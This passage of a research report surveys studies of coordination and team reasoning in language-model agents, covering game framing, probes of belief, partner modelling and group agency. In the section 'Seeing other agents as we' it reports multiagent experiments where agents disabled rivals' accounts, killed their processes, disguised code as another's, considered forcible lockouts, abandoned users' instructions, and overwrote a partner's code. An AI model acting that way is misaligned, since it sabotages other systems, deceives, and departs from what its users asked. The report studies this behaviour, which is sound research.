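For coordination, an agent's consistency across stories matters less than whether its choices shift in the same way as its partner's. If a story about friends makes every model cooperate, partners who both read it will do well. In *Framing the Game*, Robinson and Burden (2025) had a language model write stories with the structure of a Prisoner's Dilemma, varying the topic, the setting and the relationship between the players. GPT-4o cooperated with allies 72 per cent of the time and with enemies 44 per cent. Two other models showed similar patterns, so the shifts were largely predictable. On individual stories, however, the three models agreed only moderately, scoring 0.51 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement.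 The stories gave no numerical payoffs, so some may not have described the intended game. But a model's choices varied just as much when it had identified the story as a Prisoner's Dilemma.

A developer could make an agent more consistent by having it rewrite each problem in a standard form, or by averaging its choices over many equivalent descriptions. Muglich and colleagues' equivariant networks do something similar with relabelled inputs. But a standard form also removes wording that helps partners match, such as the letters and numbers that nearly all programs paired in the same way in Tiny Hanabi Fixed.

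### Acting on a belief

The theories assume that, once the frame is settled, an agent with a good idea of what the other player will do acts on it. Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, tested this assumption on Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B, all open-weight models. In one set of tests, a model repeatedly played a game with two actions, A and B, against an opponent who chose A with a fixed probability. The prompt listed the payoffs and all past moves but not the probability.

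The researchers trained a probe, a simple linear formula that estimates the opponent's strategy from the model's internal activity just before the model chooses. They also asked the model for its estimate in words. Then they calculated what the best reply to each estimate would have earned.

The best reply to the probe's estimate would have earned more than the model's own play in about 95 per cent of games. For Llama, this reply would have captured 96 per cent of the improvement that perfect knowledge of the opponent allowed. Llama's own play closed only 34 per cent of the gap between choosing at random and playing perfectly. The models' stated estimates were usually less accurate than the probe's, but the best reply to them would also have earned more than the models' own play.

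The probe doesn't show that a model holds a belief in any rich sense. A formula trained directly on the list of past moves did nearly as well, because the opponent's strategy in this game can be estimated by counting. The result that matters for the theories is that the models did worse than a player who counted moves and multiplied by the payoffs.

Part of the reason was a preference for the letter A. When A was the best reply, a model often gave it a probability above 0.9, but when B was best, B's probability was much lower and varied widely. The preference depended on the letter, not on the order of the options. In a Hi-Lo game where Hi was labeled B, this bias could lead both players to choose Lo, so they would match but earn half of what they could have.

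Sobotka and colleagues also altered the models' internal activity to look as if the opponent had a different strategy. In the two-action games, this moved choices in the expected direction in about 70 per cent of trials, compared with 50 per cent by chance. With gpt-oss in a poker game, it worked no better than chance. Writing the probe's estimate into the prompt changed choices more, but didn't reliably raise payoffs.

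The models also became worse at learning from new evidence as a game went on. If an opponent is either a type that chooses A 80 per cent of the time or a type that chooses it 40 per cent of the time, each A should double the odds of the first type. Early in a game, the probe's estimates changed by about the right amount, but by round 10 the correlation between the actual and correct changes had fallen to less than half its initial value. An agent like this would be slow to notice that its partner uses a different convention. Similarly, in Han and colleagues' Prisoner's Dilemma games, all five models' choices depended more on their own previous move than on their partner's.

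Newer models usually do better. For GPT-5.4 mini, the gap between stated belief and action mostly disappeared in games with two actions but returned in games with three. A developer could also have the language model estimate what the partner will do and an ordinary program calculate the reply. The program could just as easily search for the best combination for the pair, which would make the last step of team reasoning reliable. It would still depend on the language model for the list of options, and so for the frame.

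### Judging how many partners share the frame

A circumspect team reasoner needs to know ω, the probability that another player also team reasons, and a player who notices the grain of a wooden block needs to know how many others notice it. An agent cannot learn either quantity through self-play, because its partner always shares its frame.

In the example with three red blocks and one wavy-grained blue block, two copies of a network process the picture identically, so if one distinguishes the grain, the other does too. Training then rewards both for taking the wavy block, since they always match on it, and gives them no reason to avoid it. Suppose one of these agents meets strangers, of whom only one in ten notices the grain and takes the wavy block, while the rest pick a red block at random. The agent matches 10 per cent of the time, whereas picking a red block would have matched 30 per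 cent. (These figures are original calculations.)

Agents can learn about differences between partners if they train with partners that differ. In *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)*, Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues (2025) trained agents for Overcooked with partners that were fast at some tasks and slow at others. The agents could decide which task their partner worked on. Their only reward was for delivering soup, and nothing in their design was meant for modelling other agents. They still did better with unfamiliar partners than an agent trained with a single partner. A probe could also decode the partner's speed at each task from the agents' memory.

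The probe was much less accurate for agents that met varied partners but couldn't influence what those partners did. Variety alone was therefore not enough, and the agent learned to track a partner's abilities when it could use the information. Similarly, an agent might learn to estimate ω if some of its training partners lacked a concept it had and its reward depended on allowing for that. In the blocks example, an agent would learn to pick red if fewer than a quarter of its training partners noticed the grain.

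Two obstacles make this hard to apply to zero-shot coordination. First, the agent learns how fast a partner is by watching it, so the probe did no better than chance at the start of a game. In a one-move game, the agent has nothing to watch and can rely only on the average of the partners it trained with, which will be wrong if those partners don't resemble the ones it meets later. Second, Mon-Williams and colleagues studied how fast partners were, not what they noticed. Noticing is harder to infer than speed, because a partner that overlooks the grain behaves just like one that has seen it and decided to ignore it.

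A prompt can tell a language model about its partner. GPT-5.2 took far more risks in Cat and Dog when told that its partner was an identical copy, as if it had raised its estimate of ω. But certainty about the partner doesn't guarantee success. When Sinishaw and colleagues moved from two-player games to team games with three actions, most models scored below the equilibrium baseline, even though all the players in a game were copies of the same model.

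### Seeing other agents as "we"

In team reasoning, a player must notice that she and others could act together before she can ask what "we" should do. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which agents noticed each other quickly but drew the opposite conclusion. Three copies of a Claude model each had to rewrite the same Python program in a different language, and none knew at first that the others existed. Anthropic watched them for four hours and repeated the test 120 times with each model.

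All the models soon treated the others' work as deliberate obstruction. They disabled one another's accounts, ran scripts that repeatedly shut down the others' programs, and disguised their own code as somebody else's. In one run, Claude Mythos Preview considered locking the other two out because it thought the alternative was an endless war that would make the system unusable. It had noticed that all three could end up worse off, which is one of the features Bacharach thought would prompt a player to think as "we", but it still considered using force.

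The agents' goals conflicted, since the program could not end up in three languages. The experiment is therefore evidence about how agents interpret one another, not about pure coordination, where all players want the same outcome. The agents still shared an interest in avoiding a broken system. In many runs, agents eventually worked out that the others were following instructions like their own. They then apologised in messages or files, removed their malicious code and asked for a human to decide.

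Claude Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98 per cent of runs, while most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or not at all. Capability alone doesn't explain the difference, because the Mythos models often locked the others out before making peace. In several runs, Mythos 5 agents agreed to a contest to see which language ran fastest, and the losers abandoned their users' instructions. This is a form of group action that the users might not have wanted.

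Agents with compatible goals can also fail to act as a group. *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork*, an article from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, describes a coding agent that acknowledged its partner's warning and then overwrote the partner's code. When Anthropic asked groups of 10 to 80 agents to build a game together, older models produced conflicting work that was often abandoned. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview avoided this mainly by having each agent keep to its own files. Only Sonnet 5 combined shared files with a high rate of finished work.

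Similar agents may also look like a group only because they make the same choices. In an early version of the game-building test, 18 of 30 agents gave their branch of the code the same name. In another test, agents shared a system that could process only a limited number of jobs, and they all flooded it with requests. In one run, it accepted 117 jobs out of 2.4 million requests. The agents' choices matched, but taking turns would have been best for the group.

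Team reasoning also requires common knowledge of which combination is best, and groups of agents can fail to establish it even when they can talk. Anthropic gave groups of four agents a choice between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts known to all four agents favoured the worse option, while facts known to only one agent favoured the better one. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85 per cent of the time, and groups built on other models did so 17 to 36 per cent of the time. A single agent with all the facts was nearly always right.

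### When a group counts as an agent

Philosophers have often tied group agency to shared intentions, which are hard to look for in a neural network. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) proposes a test that depends only on behaviour. A group counts as an agent if its behaviour can be correctly predicted by treating it as a single agent that rationally pursues a goal.

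The prediction has to hold when something changes. The test compares two models of the same situation, a detailed one that includes every member and a coarse one that treats the group as a single decision-maker. A change to the detailed model, such as giving one member different preferences, has a counterpart in the coarse model. The coarse model is a valid abstraction if changing the detailed model and then summarising its outcome gives the same result as making the corresponding change in the coarse model and running it.

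In their first example, Jørgensen and colleagues prove that a common design in reinforcement learning behaves as one agent that maximises reward, although neither of its two parts has that objective. One part, the critic, learns to predict rewards, and the other, the actor, learns to choose whatever the critic rates highly.

In a second example, Jørgensen and colleagues simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens in total. Each country's citizens voted on how much to pollute, and every citizen suffered from the total pollution. The researchers changed the citizens' preferences and tried to predict the results by treating each country as one agent. The baseline always predicted the pollution levels from before the change.

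| Voting rule | Error, countries as agents | Error, baseline | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voters pay for the effect of their vote on others | 0.062 | 1.254 | 95.0% |
| Median vote wins | 0.142 | 1.248 | 88.6% |
| One randomly chosen citizen decides | 5.077 | 4.645 | −9.3% |

On this view, agency is a matter of degree and depends on how the members' choices combine. The example is a proof of concept, and it helped that Jørgensen and colleagues gave countries the same form of preferences as their citizens.

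They point out that, under this definition, anything behaves rationally if it is indifferent between all outcomes, so they call an agent non-trivial only if its behaviour would change in some other circumstances. They also prove that, under certain conditions, a group is a non-trivial agent only if at least one of its members responds to changes in how the rest of the system works.

This result implies that two reinforcement-learning agents whose policies are frozen after training would not form a non-trivial agent, however well they play together, because they do not respond to changes in the rewards. The training process does respond, since different rewards would have produced different policies. Language-model agents that read the rewards in a prompt are a harder case, because they can change their behaviour without any change to the network.

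*Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) uses statistics to look for a similar distinction. Ten agents each guess a number, and the guesses must sum to a hidden target. The agents hear only whether the sum was too high or too low. If all ten respond to "too high" by lowering their guesses by 5, the sum falls by 50 and may be too low, so the group does better if members react differently.

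One of Riedl's measures compares the group with its parts. Let V be the group's error in a round, V′ its error in the next round, and X_k agent k's guess in the first of these rounds, adjusted for the target. If I(X; Y) is the amount of information that X gives about Y, then

S = I(V; V′) − sum over all agents k of I(X_k; V′).

A positive S means that the group's present state predicts its future better than the sum of the separate predictions from each member's guesses. Riedl found signs of such structure even in groups with no special instructions, though their members' contributions were poorly aligned with the goal. Giving each agent a personality produced stable differences between agents, but these differences became complementary only when the prompt also told agents to think about what others might do.

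The measure does not suit every kind of teamwork. In an example original to this report, two agents settle on the same one of two options and repeat it forever. Each agent's choice gives one bit of information about the pair's next choice, and so does the pair's present choice, so S = 1 − 2 = −1. The score is negative because the agents carry the same information, even though they need to do so in Hi-Lo or the lever game. Riedl notes that redundancy lowers the score and uses other measures alongside it.

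### Team reasoning without deliberation

None of this refutes team reasoning if the theory was never meant to describe the steps in a player's head, a reply Gold gives in her handbook chapter. When decision theorists call a choice reasoned, they usually mean that it fits what a rational person with certain beliefs and goals would do. She compares this with the neuroscientist David Marr's distinction between what a system computes and how it does so. Team reasoning describes the goal and the logic behind the result, which many different processes could produce.

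Hurley and Bacharach both held versions of this view. Hurley argued that the processes behind a rational choice need not resemble the theory that explains why it is rational. Bacharach did not expect people to be able to identify the principles they follow, even when those principles are sound. Gold also reports the philosopher Elisabeth Pacherie's argument that Bacharach's theory suits young children, who cooperate without a sophisticated understanding of other minds. If a child can count as a team reasoner without being able to explain the reasoning, perhaps a neural network can too.

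Team reasoning is a fair description of what other-play training computes. In the lever game, agents trained this way pull the odd lever, as a team reasoner would, but they have no concept of "we". The logic comes from the training objective, and the finished agent carries out the result.

But it is easy to find an "as if" explanation that fits choices already observed. A useful one must also predict what the agent does when the game changes. Han and colleagues' experiment tested this by changing the units, and all five models failed, Grok by a wide margin and Claude Haiku 4.5 by a small one.

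The lever game offers a sharper test. Suppose k levers pay 1 and one lever pays a smaller amount, r. Players who can tell levers apart only by payoff match on a 1.0 lever with probability 1/k, so a team reasoner who allows for this should pull the odd lever only if r is above 1/k. An agent that has merely learned to pick the odd one out will pull it whatever it pays, and a level-1 player will never pull it. (The cases in the table are original.)

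| Levers that pay 1 | Odd lever pays | Team reasoner | Habit of picking the odd one out | Level-1 player |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.9 | Odd lever | Odd lever | A 1.0 lever |
| 9 | 0.05 | A 1.0 lever | Odd lever | A 1.0 lever |
| 2 | 0.6 | Odd lever | Odd lever | A 1.0 lever |
| 2 | 0.4 | A 1.0 lever | Odd lever | A 1.0 lever |

If an agent switched at 1/k for values of k and r not seen in training, that would be good evidence for team reasoning in the "as if" sense. It should also switch at the same point when the payoffs are in cents or the levers have new names. In a Prisoner's Dilemma where a lone cooperator hurts the group, it should start to cooperate only when enough of its partners think as "we" to pass Bacharach's threshold. Coordination games are a better first test because cooperation in a Prisoner's Dilemma could also come from altruism or from expecting the other player to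 cooperate, as Gold points out for people.

Another test could adapt an experiment by Bacharach and Gerardo Guerra in which an option's name drew players towards the worse choice. In a Hi-Lo game, the lower-paying option might be called "rose", with a note that most earlier players chose it. If drawing attention to the group leads players to choose Hi despite the name, this suggests that thinking as "we" affects their choice. Bacharach and Guerra's small pilot with people gave modest support for this.

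Researchers can also examine the internal activity of artificial agents. If a policy uses team reasoning, some part of that activity should track whether the partner shares its frame, and changing that part should change the policy's choice in the way the theory predicts. Sobotka and colleagues' methods could test this, although in their experiments such changes had only a weak effect on the models' behavior.
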